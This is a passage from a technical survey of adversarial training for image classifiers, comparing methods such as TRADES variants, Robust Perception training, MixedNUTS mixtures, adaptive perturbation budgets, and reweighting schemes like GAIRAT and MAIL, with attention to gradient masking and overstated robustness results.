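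One approximation is to train on soft labels, which spread some probability over the wrong classes. ADR, a 2024 method, generates them during training without a separate teacher. In figures that Wang and Liu collected for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, ADR has 84.67% clean accuracy and 53.25% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 87.66% and 52.65% for standard adversarial training with averaged weights. ADR is therefore 0.6 points more accurate under attack but about 3 points less accurate on clean images.

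### Revising the divergence

In *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) kept the structure of TRADES but changed its divergence. They proved that, for training, the KL divergence is equivalent to the sum of a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy with soft labels.

The gradients show why. Let $a$ be the clean logits, with probabilities $p$, and $b$ the attacked logits, with probabilities $q$. Then

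$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial b_i}=q_i-p_i,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial a_i}=\sum_j p_i p_j\big[(a_i-a_j)-(b_i-b_j)\big]$$

The first expression is the gradient of a cross-entropy with the clean prediction as its label. The second is the gradient of a squared error between logit differences, with each pair of classes weighted by $p_i p_j$.

This weight shrinks as the clean prediction becomes more confident. For two classes, it is 0.24 when the prediction is split 60 to 40 between them, but about 0.01 when the split is 99 to 1. A confident clean prediction therefore hardly moves towards the attacked one, even when the two are far apart.

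Cui and colleagues' improved version, the IKL loss, makes two changes. It applies the squared error to both sets of logits, which matters most in distillation, where a fixed teacher network supplies one of the predictions and the squared error would otherwise have no effect. It also bases the weights on information about the whole class instead of one image's prediction, which may be unreliable. A successor, *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, makes the weights smoother.

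Cui and colleagues reported record robustness on RobustBench. That record also depends on the network and the training data, so it does not show how much the loss contributed.

### Robust Perception training

Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training over-learns the images on which attacks succeed, contrary to the common view that the network has not learned them well enough. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each image's logits moved. In an ordinary network under random noise, the logits moved more on images that the network then got wrong, but in an adversarially trained network under 20-step PGD, they moved less on images where the attack succeeded. In Wang and Liu's account, the adversarially trained network treats the perturbation as noise and ignores information that could help place the decision boundary.

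Over-learning is only one possible explanation for this measurement. In the two-pixel example, the attack moves both pictures' scores equally but changes the predicted class of only the one that starts closer to the boundary. Images near a deep network's decision boundary may also start with smaller logits, which would leave the logits less room to change.

Their remedy, Robust Perception training, asks the logits $z$ to change at a steady rate between the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$. With $m$ as the image halfway between them, the loss is

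$$L(\theta,x',y)+\gamma\,\mathrm{MSE}\Big(2\big[z(m)-z(x)\big],\;2\big[z(x')-z(m)\big]\Big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\gamma$ a weight. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 on the clean image and 1 on the attacked one. If the logit at the midpoint is 3, the penalty for that class is zero. If it is 4.5, the two halves of the path have slopes of −1 and −7, and the squared difference is 36. TRADES would penalise the drop from 5 to 1 in either case. Robust Perception training accepts the drop and penalises only the sudden part, much like the linearity penalties that prevent catastrophic overfitting in fast training.

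Computing the extra term requires the clean image and the midpoint as well as the attacked image in every update. By the earlier count, this raises the computation from 23 forward passes per batch to about 29.

Wang and Liu added the term to four methods: standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART (which applies a divergence penalty mainly to misclassified images) and Consistency-AT (which trains the model to make similar predictions on attacked versions of two altered copies of an image). They tested each method on three datasets under two norms, always with ResNet-18. Clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack both rose in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The largest failure was MART on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where clean accuracy fell by 2.49 points and robust accuracy rose by 0.33.

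The loss used to compare the two halves of the path made little difference, and the midpoint worked as well as any other position.

### Mixing a robust and an accurate classifier

The other approach trains nothing new. A mixed classifier runs an ordinary network $g$ and a robust network $h$ on the same image and averages their class probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g(x)+\alpha\,h(x),\qquad \alpha\ge\tfrac12$$

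The mixture works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even if the right answers are on attacked images and the wrong ones on clean images. With a weight of $\alpha=0.8$ on the robust network, consider an ordinary network that puts all its probability on one class. On a clean picture of a cat, the robust network wrongly gives dog 0.45 and cat 0.40, but the ordinary network picks cat, so the mixture favors cat by 0.52 to 0.36. Under attack, the ordinary network picks dog, but the robust network gives cat 0.70 and dog 0.20, so the mixture still favors cat, by 0.56 to 0.36.

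In general, the robust network's choice wins if its lead over the ordinary network's choice is more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, here 0.25. An attack that leaves the lead above this threshold cannot change the answer, however badly it fools the ordinary network.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) refines this scheme. Ordinary networks are often most confident when an attack has fooled them, so MixedNUTS uses only their top class, not their confidence. It then standardises the robust network's logits, pushes the small ones towards zero, and raises the rest to a power. This makes the robust network's confident predictions more confident and its doubtful ones less so, so the ordinary network mainly decides the cases where the robust one is unsure.

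The reshaping has three parameters. To set them, MixedNUTS attacks the robust network on 1,000 images, which took about an hour on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100 and almost three hours for ImageNet. It then tries 512 combinations on the saved outputs, which takes seconds. On the CIFAR datasets, the chosen settings had to keep 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack.

In the $\ell_\infty$ category, the robust CIFAR-10 model with the smallest clean-accuracy gap to the best ordinary model is a mixture of models. Bunzel identifies it as MixedNUTS and gives the gap as 4.27 points. That gap implies a clean accuracy of 95.23%, which Bai, Zhou and colleagues list for adaptive smoothing, an earlier mixture that trains an extra network to set the mixing weight. MixedNUTS has a clean accuracy of 95.19%, a gap of 4.31 points.

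### What a mixture costs, and how its designers attacked it

A mixture runs two networks on every image. MixedNUTS needs 39% more arithmetic than its robust network alone on CIFAR-100 and 101% more on ImageNet. The increase is only 25% on CIFAR-10 because the robust network used there already needs an unusually large amount of arithmetic. The number of weights to store nearly doubles in all three cases.

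A standard attack on a mixture could fail through gradient masking, because a vote for one class has no gradient. To test their mixture, Bai, Zhou and colleagues built a smooth stand-in that uses the ordinary network's full probabilities and mostly the robust network's original logits. AutoAttack used the stand-in's gradients to attack the real mixture. The gradient-free Square Attack then found no vulnerable image that the other attacks had missed.

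When the attack used the reshaped logits instead, measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.80% to 42.97%, and Square Attack succeeded on 12 images where the gradient-based attacks had failed. The reshaping therefore caused some gradient masking, and a test not adapted to it would have overstated robust accuracy by more than a percentage point.

### Moving along the curve or shifting it

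Changing β moves a network along a trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. A method shifts the curve if it improves both, or if it improves one and loses clearly less of the other than a change in β would. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after each change. Both figures are for the same network, except for mixtures, where "before" is the robust network alone. The perturbation budget is 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

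| Change | Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training → TRADES | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 82.92 → 79.67 | 46.74 → 47.62 |
| Standard training → TRADES | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 56.56 → 55.39 | 25.02 → 24.51 |
| Robust Perception added to standard training | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 82.92 → 83.20 | 46.74 → 48.00 |
| Robust Perception added to standard training | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 56.56 → 58.22 | 25.02 → 24.88 |
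| Robust Perception added to TRADES | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 55.39 → 57.50 | 24.51 → 25.05 |
| Robust Perception added to ReBAT | WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 85.25 → 86.76 | 54.78 → 54.97 |
| MixedNUTS | WideResNet-70-16 variant | CIFAR-10 | 93.27 → 95.19 | 71.07 → 69.71 |
| MixedNUTS | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 75.22 → 83.08 | 42.67 → 41.80 |
| MixedNUTS | Swin-L | ImageNet | 78.92 → 81.48 | 59.56 → 58.50 |

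"Standard training" here means standard adversarial training. ReBAT is a 2023 method that averages weights and adjusts the balance between training and attack.

TRADES moves along the trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy, while Robust Perception training seems to shift the curve, but only slightly. Its gains under AutoAttack are mostly about one percentage point or less, and Wang and Liu don't report the variation between runs. On ReBAT, the strongest baseline, nearly all of the gain is in clean accuracy. Weight averaging improved PGD training far more in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

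MixedNUTS raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy in all three cases. For each point of clean accuracy gained, it loses 0.11 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, 0.41 on ImageNet and 0.71 on CIFAR-10. Lowering β from 5 to 3 in Zhang and colleagues' sweep lost 0.46 points for each point gained. The comparison is rough because that sweep used a much weaker network and a weaker attack, but MixedNUTS does far better than lowering β only on CIFAR-100.

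In a more direct test, Bai, Zhou and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at four values of β, then mixed the networks trained with the lowest and highest β. On 1,000 test images, the mixtures reached better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than the TRADES networks. Enlarging a TRADES network to the size of the mixture did not improve it, but they kept the original training schedule, which may not suit the larger network.

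In the main experiments, part of the gain also comes from data, because the ordinary networks in the mixture had trained on large additional image collections.

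## Setting the perturbation size for each image or pixel

New losses and mixed classifiers mostly keep the budget of 8/255 for every value in every training image. In the two-pixel example, this budget is too large for the first image, where an 8/255 attack succeeds, and far too small for the second, which withstands changes of up to 102/255 in both pixels. Several methods therefore give each image, or each pixel, its own budget.

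### The case against a single budget

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) attributes the loss of clean accuracy to training images near the decision boundary. If a picture of a bird is very similar to some possible pictures of deer, a network that answers "bird" for every image within 8/255 of it will misclassify some deer at test time. Pictures far from the boundary could be perturbed by more than 8/255 without crossing it, so that limit is too small for them.

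Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, illustrate the problem using two classes of points that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with perturbations of up to 1 found nearly the best line. With perturbations of up to 4, no line could protect every point, and training found a much worse one.

They also found that training with larger budgets lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the network could fit the training set. They trained networks at budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 (just under 8/255) and tested all of them at 0.01. Each network classified more than 99% of the attacked training images correctly, but robust accuracy on test images fell from 69.79% at the smallest training budget to 69.06% and 66.04% at the larger ones.

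The bird example is less certain. An image can lie near the boundary because a small change alters what it shows, or because the network has put the boundary in the wrong place. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured and the label changes that Tramèr and colleagues describe both suggest that 8/255 is too small to change what most CIFAR-10 pictures show. Balaji and colleagues show pictures that seem to change class at 8/255 to 16/255, but they did not ask people to label them. Their algorithm measures only the distance to the network's boundary, so it shrinks the budget whether or not that boundary is in the right place.

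### Adjusting each budget by trial

Instance-adaptive training stores a budget for every training image and updates it once per epoch:

1. Attack the image with a budget 1.9/255 above the stored one. If the network still classifies it correctly, choose the larger budget.
2. Otherwise, attack it with the stored budget, and keep that budget if the network withstands the attack.
3. If both attacks succeed, choose a budget 1.9/255 below the stored one.
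4. Move the stored budget a tenth of the way towards the chosen one, and train on an attack of the resulting size.

Training uses the unperturbed version of any image that the network misclassifies without an attack. An image's perturbation budget can change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch, so it needs about 16 epochs to grow from 8/255 to 11/255, roughly where the average settled. On the CIFAR datasets, every image has a budget of 8/255 for the first five to ten epochs, because a network early in training misclassifies almost every attacked image and the budgets would otherwise shrink quickly.

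Choosing the perturbation size takes up to two extra attacks per image. If each attack has ten steps, a batch needs about 66 forward passes instead of 23.

Customized adversarial training, the method of Cheng and colleagues, needs only one attack to both set an image's perturbation budget and produce the training image. Each image's budget starts at zero, and each attack uses the current budget plus 0.005 (about 1.3/255). If the attack fails, the image keeps the larger budget, up to a maximum of 8/255. If it succeeds, the budget stays the same.

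The method also softens the label. Cheng and colleagues reason that at the decision boundary between two classes, the right prediction is 50% for each, so a heavily perturbed image should not have a label of 100%. For an image with budget $\epsilon_i$, the training label is

$$\tilde{y}_i=(1-10\,\epsilon_i)\,y_i+10\,\epsilon_i\,u$$

where $u$ is a random set of class probabilities. At 8/255, the correct class gets about 72% on average. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, neither varying the budgets nor softening the labels improved robust accuracy much alone, but the combination did.

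Cheng and colleagues report 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% under 20-step PGD for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, where standard adversarial training reached 87.30% and 52.68%. The robust figure is almost certainly too high. The same network scored only 61.88% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which compares the logits of the correct class and its strongest rival, and the gap of more than 11 points suggests that PGD missed errors. A version trained with a similar logit term scored 71.67% under that attack. This also looks high, because it is close to the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench, which took years of larger networks and more data to reach. The tests included PGD with up to 500 steps and attacks transferred from ordinary networks, but not AutoAttack.

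### Training each image at its margin

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) aim to increase each image's margin, its distance to the decision boundary. They show that a network can do this by lowering its loss at the nearest point where the predicted class changes. For the first two-pixel picture, that point is the 5.1/255 attack, where the score is zero. Training there makes the score positive, which moves the boundary outwards, so the next attack needs a larger perturbation.

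Because a deep network's margin has no simple formula, the method uses PGD to find a harmful direction, then searches along it for the distance at which the predicted class changes. A preset maximum limits how far the margin can grow. As in instance-adaptive training, misclassified images stay unaltered.

According to the theory, adversarial training with a fixed budget raises a lower bound on an image's margin if the budget is smaller than that margin. If the budget is larger, training raises only an upper bound, so the margin may not grow. This suggests that full-strength attacks are least reliable for the images that most need a wider margin. It also supports starting with a small budget and increasing it during training.

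### A smaller budget for less important pixels

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, vary the perturbation budget within each image. They first divided CIFAR-10 images into quarters and trained two ResNet-18 networks, each with a budget of 6/255 in one quarter and 12/255 in the other three. The network with the smaller budget at the bottom right reached 76.77% clean accuracy and 46.75% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The network with the smaller budget at the upper left had the same total budget but reached 78.00% and 47.69%.

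The method finds the important pixels with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to map the regions that contribute most to a prediction. During the attack, pixels in those regions keep a perturbation limit of 8/255, while the limit for the rest is 7/255. The first 20 of 80 epochs use standard adversarial training because an untrained network's map would be unreliable.

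The method raised clean accuracy in every comparison, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed level or rose by up to 0.9 points when the map was updated every epoch. Lowering the budget to 7/255 everywhere would probably raise clean accuracy too, so the AutoAttack results are better evidence that the map picks useful pixels.

The baselines were weak, though, and the gains might be smaller over stronger ones. With standard adversarial training, ResNet-18 reached 41.63% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.74% for the same network in *Robust Alignment*. On Tiny-ImageNet, a WideResNet-34-10 reached 10.53%, compared with 17.07% for the much smaller ResNet-18.

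Zhang, Liu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method, with a perturbation size of 12/255 on the pixels the map marks as important and 8/255 elsewhere. After 100 steps of this attack, their CIFAR-10 network scored 36.84% and the standard one 36.72%, so the method made little difference.

### The dispute over boundary examples

Boundary examples are training images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close to the decision boundary. Instance-adaptive, customized and max-margin training use smaller perturbations on these images. GAIRAT and MAIL instead give them more weight in the loss, and *Everyone Matters* describes a method that moves the boundary away fastest from the images with the smallest margins.

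Some argue for emphasizing the images with small margins because an attacker can make the network misclassify them, so a network with limited capacity should devote it to them. Others argue for weaker attacks on these images because the network may fail on them however it is trained, and may distort its decision boundary in trying to fit them. The two views partly agree, since Cheng and colleagues justify smaller budgets with a bound on test error that depends mostly on the images with the smallest margins, which is also a reason to emphasize those images most.

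*Robust Alignment* tested how much boundary examples matter. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and counted an image as a boundary example if the network classified it correctly but misclassified it under an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. In separate runs, they reduced the perturbation to 0.8/255 or removed it, either for the boundary examples or for the other correctly classified images. Misclassified images stayed unaltered throughout.

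Weakening or removing the attack on boundary examples barely changed robust accuracy, and the 0.8/255 perturbation raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness. The researchers conclude that fully perturbed boundary examples add noise to training without teaching the network patterns that carry over to new images.

Group size may explain much of this result. In the main experiments, after standard training of the same network, the gap between clean and AutoAttack accuracy is about 4.5 points for each 1/255 of budget. If the drop is roughly even, only about 4% of images are correctly classified but fail at 0.8/255, while nearly 80% are in the other group. Losch and colleagues found that attacking only half the images lowered robust accuracy by just a few points under the $\ell_2$ norm, so weakening the attack on any 4% of images should hardly matter.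 A fairer control would weaken the attack on an equally small random set of the other images.

### RAAT

RAAT, the training method in *Robust Alignment*, applies this finding as a fixed rule. It first attacks each image at 0.8/255. If the network still classifies the image correctly, RAAT trains on the full 8/255 attack, and otherwise on the weak one. The published loss also uses the weak attack on images that the network misclassifies before any attack, so the rule affects many more images than the boundary examples alone.

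The second component is an interpolation-consistency term. RAAT makes two randomly altered copies of each image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and attacks both to get $x_1'$ and $x_2'$. With $x^*$ as the attacked image chosen by the rule above, the loss is

$$L(\theta,x^*,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\Big(p\big(b\,x_1'+(1-b)\,x_2'\big)\,\Big\|\,b\,p(x_1)+(1-b)\,p(x_2)\Big)$$

where $b$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\lambda$ is 1, and the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric version of the KL divergence. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one clean copy and 0.7 on the other, and $b$ is one half, its target for the average of the two attacked copies is 0.8. The term applies only to images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

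The aim is for the network's response to change gradually between nearby images instead of staying constant. *Robust Alignment* proves that the term penalises curvature in the network's output, but only in the limit as the attack budget shrinks to zero. The theorem therefore describes smoothness between the two copies and does not establish that the network resists attacks.

RAAT's lead over its closest competitor is small. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.42% and 47.72% for Consistency-AT. The standard deviation across three runs was 0.2 to 0.3 points for each figure. On CIFAR-100, the two methods tied on clean accuracy and RAAT led by 0.26 points under AutoAttack. A RAAT variant with MART's losses reached the highest robust accuracy on WideResNet-28-10, 52.10%, but its clean accuracy of 82.80% was 4.7 points below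 standard training.

RAAT also needs far more computation. If the weak attack takes ten steps, as the full attacks do, the attacks alone need at least 60 forward passes per batch, compared with 20 in standard training.

### Training below the test budget

A standard test still attacks every image at the full budget, but training can use smaller budgets. The test uses different images, so a training image's budget matters only through its effect on the network's decision boundary. A smaller budget lowers robust accuracy if the full budget would have pushed the boundary far enough from similar test images, but not otherwise.

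The table shows accuracy in percent before and after each change. The max-margin comparison comes from *Robust Alignment*, which collected results from several papers.

| Change | Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → instance-adaptive | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.20 → 87.26 | 42.36 → 41.16 | PGD-1000, 8/255 |
| Standard → instance-adaptive | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 55.11 → 63.90 | 19.91 → 17.11 | PGD-1000, 8/255 |
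| Standard → instance-adaptive | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50.99 → 62.71 | 49.11 → 54.63 | Targeted PGD-1000, 8/255 |
| Standard → instance-adaptive | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50.99 → 62.71 | 35.82 → 22.72 | Targeted PGD-1000, 16/255 |
| Standard with averaged weights → max-margin | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.50 → 85.50 | 49.89 → 37.20 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| Standard → pixel-reweighted | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.58 → 83.42 | 41.63 → 41.74 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
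| TRADES → pixel-reweighted TRADES | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.16 → 79.36 | 45.05 → 45.97 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| Standard → RAAT | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92 → 83.69 | 46.74 → 47.94 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| ReBAT → RAAT added to ReBAT | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.09 → 82.76 | 50.72 → 51.65 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |

The drawback of smaller budgets is clearest on ImageNet. Instance-adaptive training beat a standard network trained at 16/255 when both were attacked at 8/255, but did 13 points worse at 16/255. Some of that loss could be legitimate, since a 16/255 change can occasionally alter what a picture shows, but the single known example cited by Tramèr and colleagues cannot account for 13 points. The attacks were also targeted at one random wrong class, which makes them easier to withstand than attacks that can cause any error.

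A small budget can also perpetuate itself. If the network fails on an image early in training, the algorithm uses a smaller perturbation for that image, which puts less pressure on the network to improve on it. Balaji and colleagues saw signs of this when they omitted the initial training epochs at a uniform 8/255. Robust accuracy of ResNet-18 under 1,000-step PGD fell from 41.16% to 38.08% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.11% to 13.30% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy rose by 2.4 and 4.4 points.

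It is unclear how much of instance-adaptive training's clean accuracy comes from its per-image budgets. The average budget, about 11/255, is larger than the test budget, and Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that unnecessarily wide margins hurt clean accuracy. The method also does not attack misclassified images during training, which probably raises clean accuracy by itself, but Balaji and colleagues did not test that rule separately.

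Max-margin training gains 2 points of clean accuracy but loses 12.7 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. Weight averaging accounts for part of that gap, but standard adversarial training of a similar network, ResNet-18, still reached 46.74% without averaging. The two methods that kept their robust accuracy under AutoAttack make narrower changes. Pixel-reweighted training lowers some pixels' budgets by only 1/255, and RAAT cuts the budget sharply but only for images that a very weak attack already defeats.

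## Weighting training examples by their distance from the decision boundary

One response to the dispute over boundary examples is to use smaller perturbation budgets for images near the decision boundary. Reweighting methods take the opposite approach, attacking every image at the full 8/255 and giving vulnerable images more weight in the parameter updates.

### The weighted loss

Reweighting replaces the plain average of the adversarial losses with a weighted one:

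$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=1$$

The weights average one, so updates stay about as large as in standard adversarial training, and giving some images more weight means giving others less. In a batch of four, raising one weight to 2.5 leaves a total of 1.5 for the other three. Weighting doesn't reduce computation, because every image still goes through the attack.

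In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue that training images should be weighted unequally because adversarial training requires more capacity than a network has. Their networks rarely reached zero error on attacked training images in 100 epochs, and much larger networks did only slightly better. They reason that if capacity is scarce, the network should use it on the images closest to the decision boundary. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, similarly places its boundary according to the nearest points.

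Network capacity is not always scarce, since the networks of Cheng and colleagues fitted nearly all their attacked training images. The shortage may be specific to small networks and short training runs.

### MART and misclassified images

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, emphasized images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. They based this choice on an experiment, described in the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), in which they trained a network with ten-step PGD until it classified 87% of the training images correctly. They then compared the misclassified 13% with an equally large sample of correctly classified images. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed during training reduced the final robustness drastically, while leaving the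 correctly classified sample unperturbed had only a slight effect.

Instance-adaptive and max-margin training leave exactly these misclassified images unperturbed, which may explain part of the robustness they lose.

The resulting method is misclassification-aware adversarial training, or MART. With $x'$ as the attacked image, its loss is

$$-\ln p_y(x')-\ln\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

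The second term penalises confidence in the most probable wrong class. The last term is the TRADES penalty multiplied by an image weight. An image whose correct class has a clean probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.10 gets 0.90, which is 18 times as much. MART departs from the general formula because its first two terms weight all images equally, so every image contributes to the loss.

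### GAIRAT and the number of attack steps

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' own method, geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), does weight the main loss. It estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting how many PGD steps the network withstands. Before each of the $K$ steps, it checks whether the network still classifies the image correctly, and adds one to a count $k$ if so. The weight is

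$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2k/K)\big)}{2}$$

followed by a division that makes the weights in each batch average one. With $\lambda=0$ and $K=10$, the weights before that division are:

| Checks passed, $k$ | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |

The model misclassifies an image with $k=0$ before the attack has changed it, and still classifies an image with $k=10$ correctly after nine steps. The weight curve is so steep that it is almost a step function. Suppose a batch of 128 has 26 images with $k=0$ and 102 with $k=10$. After normalization, each of the 26 has a weight of about 4.9, and the other 102 together have about 0.02% of the total weight.

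In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2. In effect, the method prunes most of the data after computing adversarial examples for all of it.

GAIRAT starts with equal weights because step counts mean little early in training. In the main experiments, the weights stayed equal for the first 60 of 120 epochs. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-32-10, GAIRAT reached 57.81% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 51.96% for standard adversarial training, and lost about a point of clean accuracy. Under a stronger test, with five random starts of 40 steps each, the figures were 55.61% and 51.28%. Raising robustness by four to six points without extra data or a larger network would have been a major advance.

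### The re-evaluation

Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, modified the PGD attack by multiplying the network's logits by 10 before computing the loss. Scaling all logits equally changes the gradients that guide the attack but never the network's predictions. With this change, GAIRAT's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 55% to 44%, below that of standard adversarial training.

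They traced the weakness to the rescaled loss, which biases the network towards certain images. An image with a weight of 0.00005 adds almost nothing to the loss, so training barely widens the lead of its correct class and its logits stay close together. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this by plotting the logit margins of attacked training images. Standard adversarial training produced two groups, one with margins near zero and one with comfortable margins. GAIRAT and similar methods produced a single sharp peak near zero, because they had shrunk the margins of the easy images without widening those of the hard ones.

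Close logits mislead PGD because of the way the attack's gradient combines the classes:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{k\ne y}p_k\,\nabla_x\,(f_k-f_y)$$

The attack pushes the image towards every wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0, the strongest rival 0.8 and eight other classes 0. The rival then gets only 22% of the push, and the other 78% goes towards classes that are much harder to reach. Multiplying the logits by 10 makes them 10, 8 and 0, which raises the rival's share to 99.7%, so the attack moves almost entirely towards the nearest error.

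This is gradient masking, but its cause is the opposite of that in the two-pixel example, where very large logits flattened the gradient. More steps and more random starts did not expose the problem because they repeat the same poorly aimed search. The Carlini-Wagner attack does expose it because it directly targets the strongest rival class. So does AutoAttack, which Hitaj and colleagues did not run. In Gao and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, GAIRAT scored 56.29% under PGD, 45.77% under Carlini-Wagner and 32.57% under AutoAttack. Standard adversarial training scored 51.16%, 49.74% and 48.57%.

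### The replies

The published GAIRAT paper does not cite the re-evaluation, but it concedes that the method "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks". Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training on PGD examples and testing on Carlini-Wagner ones, which they consider a common defect of defences without a proof of robustness. They add that nobody can expect training on one attack to protect against all others.

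Two results count against this explanation. Standard adversarial training has the same mismatch, but its accuracy fell by less than two points under Carlini-Wagner in the figures above. Gao and colleagues also trained GAIRAT on Carlini-Wagner examples, and its accuracy under that attack dropped as before.

The other reply was a stronger model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 extra images, and it reached 59.64% under AutoAttack. The RobustBench row directly below it belongs to Carmon and colleagues, who in 2019 trained the same kind of network on the same extra images with a TRADES-type loss and no image weights:

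| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Test budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT variant with extra data | 89.36 | 59.64 | 0.031 (about 7.9/255) |
| Carmon and colleagues, no image weights | 89.69 | 59.53 | 8/255 |
| MART with extra data | 87.50 | 56.29 | 8/255 |

The GAIRAT network's lead of 0.11 points is smaller than the effect of testing it at a budget of 7.9/255 instead of 8/255. Its score falls by about 30 points between no attack and 7.9/255, or nearly 4 points for each 1/255. At that rate, testing it at 8/255 would lower its score by about a third of a point and put it behind.

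The extra-data model is also a poor test of GAIRAT, because its loss gives every image a total weight of one. Training attacks each image with both PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and the loss multiplies the first divergence penalty by $w$ and the second by $1-w$, so $w$ determines only which attack counts more for that image.

MART's results are similar. It used the same network type and extra images, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' code repository lists its reported robust accuracy as 65.04%, against 62.5% for Carmon and colleagues. But under AutoAttack, MART is more than three percentage points behind.

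### Gentler weights

Some of the GAIRAT researchers soon worked on replacements. Three of them worked with Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) on *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, which says that GAIRAT's apparent gain probably came from obfuscated gradients, another name for gradient masking. It also criticises the step count for taking only a few values and depending on the path of the attack. In one case, PGD stalled after 14 steps and the image passed all 50 checks, while a better optimiser fooled the network at step 15. GAIRAT would have treated this vulnerable image as one of the safest.

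Their method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), uses the network's probabilities instead. The margin is the probability of the correct class minus that of the strongest wrong class, usually on the attacked image, and the weight before normalisation is

$$w=\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma\,(\text{margin}-\beta)\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how steeply the weight falls and $\beta$ sets where. Wang, Liu and colleagues used very different settings for standard adversarial training ($\gamma=10$, $\beta=-0.5$) and for TRADES ($\gamma=2$, $\beta=0$), which give these weights:

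| Margin on the attacked image | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL with standard training | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.0000008 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

With the steep setting, an image exactly on the boundary gets less than a hundredth of the weight of one that the network gets badly wrong. This version therefore mainly emphasises badly misclassified images, although its stated aim is to emphasise images near the boundary, and it has the same weakness as GAIRAT. With the gentle setting, no image can have more than about seven times the weight of another, and the clean-image term of TRADES stays unweighted.

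On ResNet-18, the steep version scored 44.22% under AutoAttack, slightly below its unweighted baseline of 44.90%, while the gentle version raised TRADES from 48.10% to 50.60%. On WideResNet-32-10, the gentle version's gain over TRADES shrank to half a percentage point.

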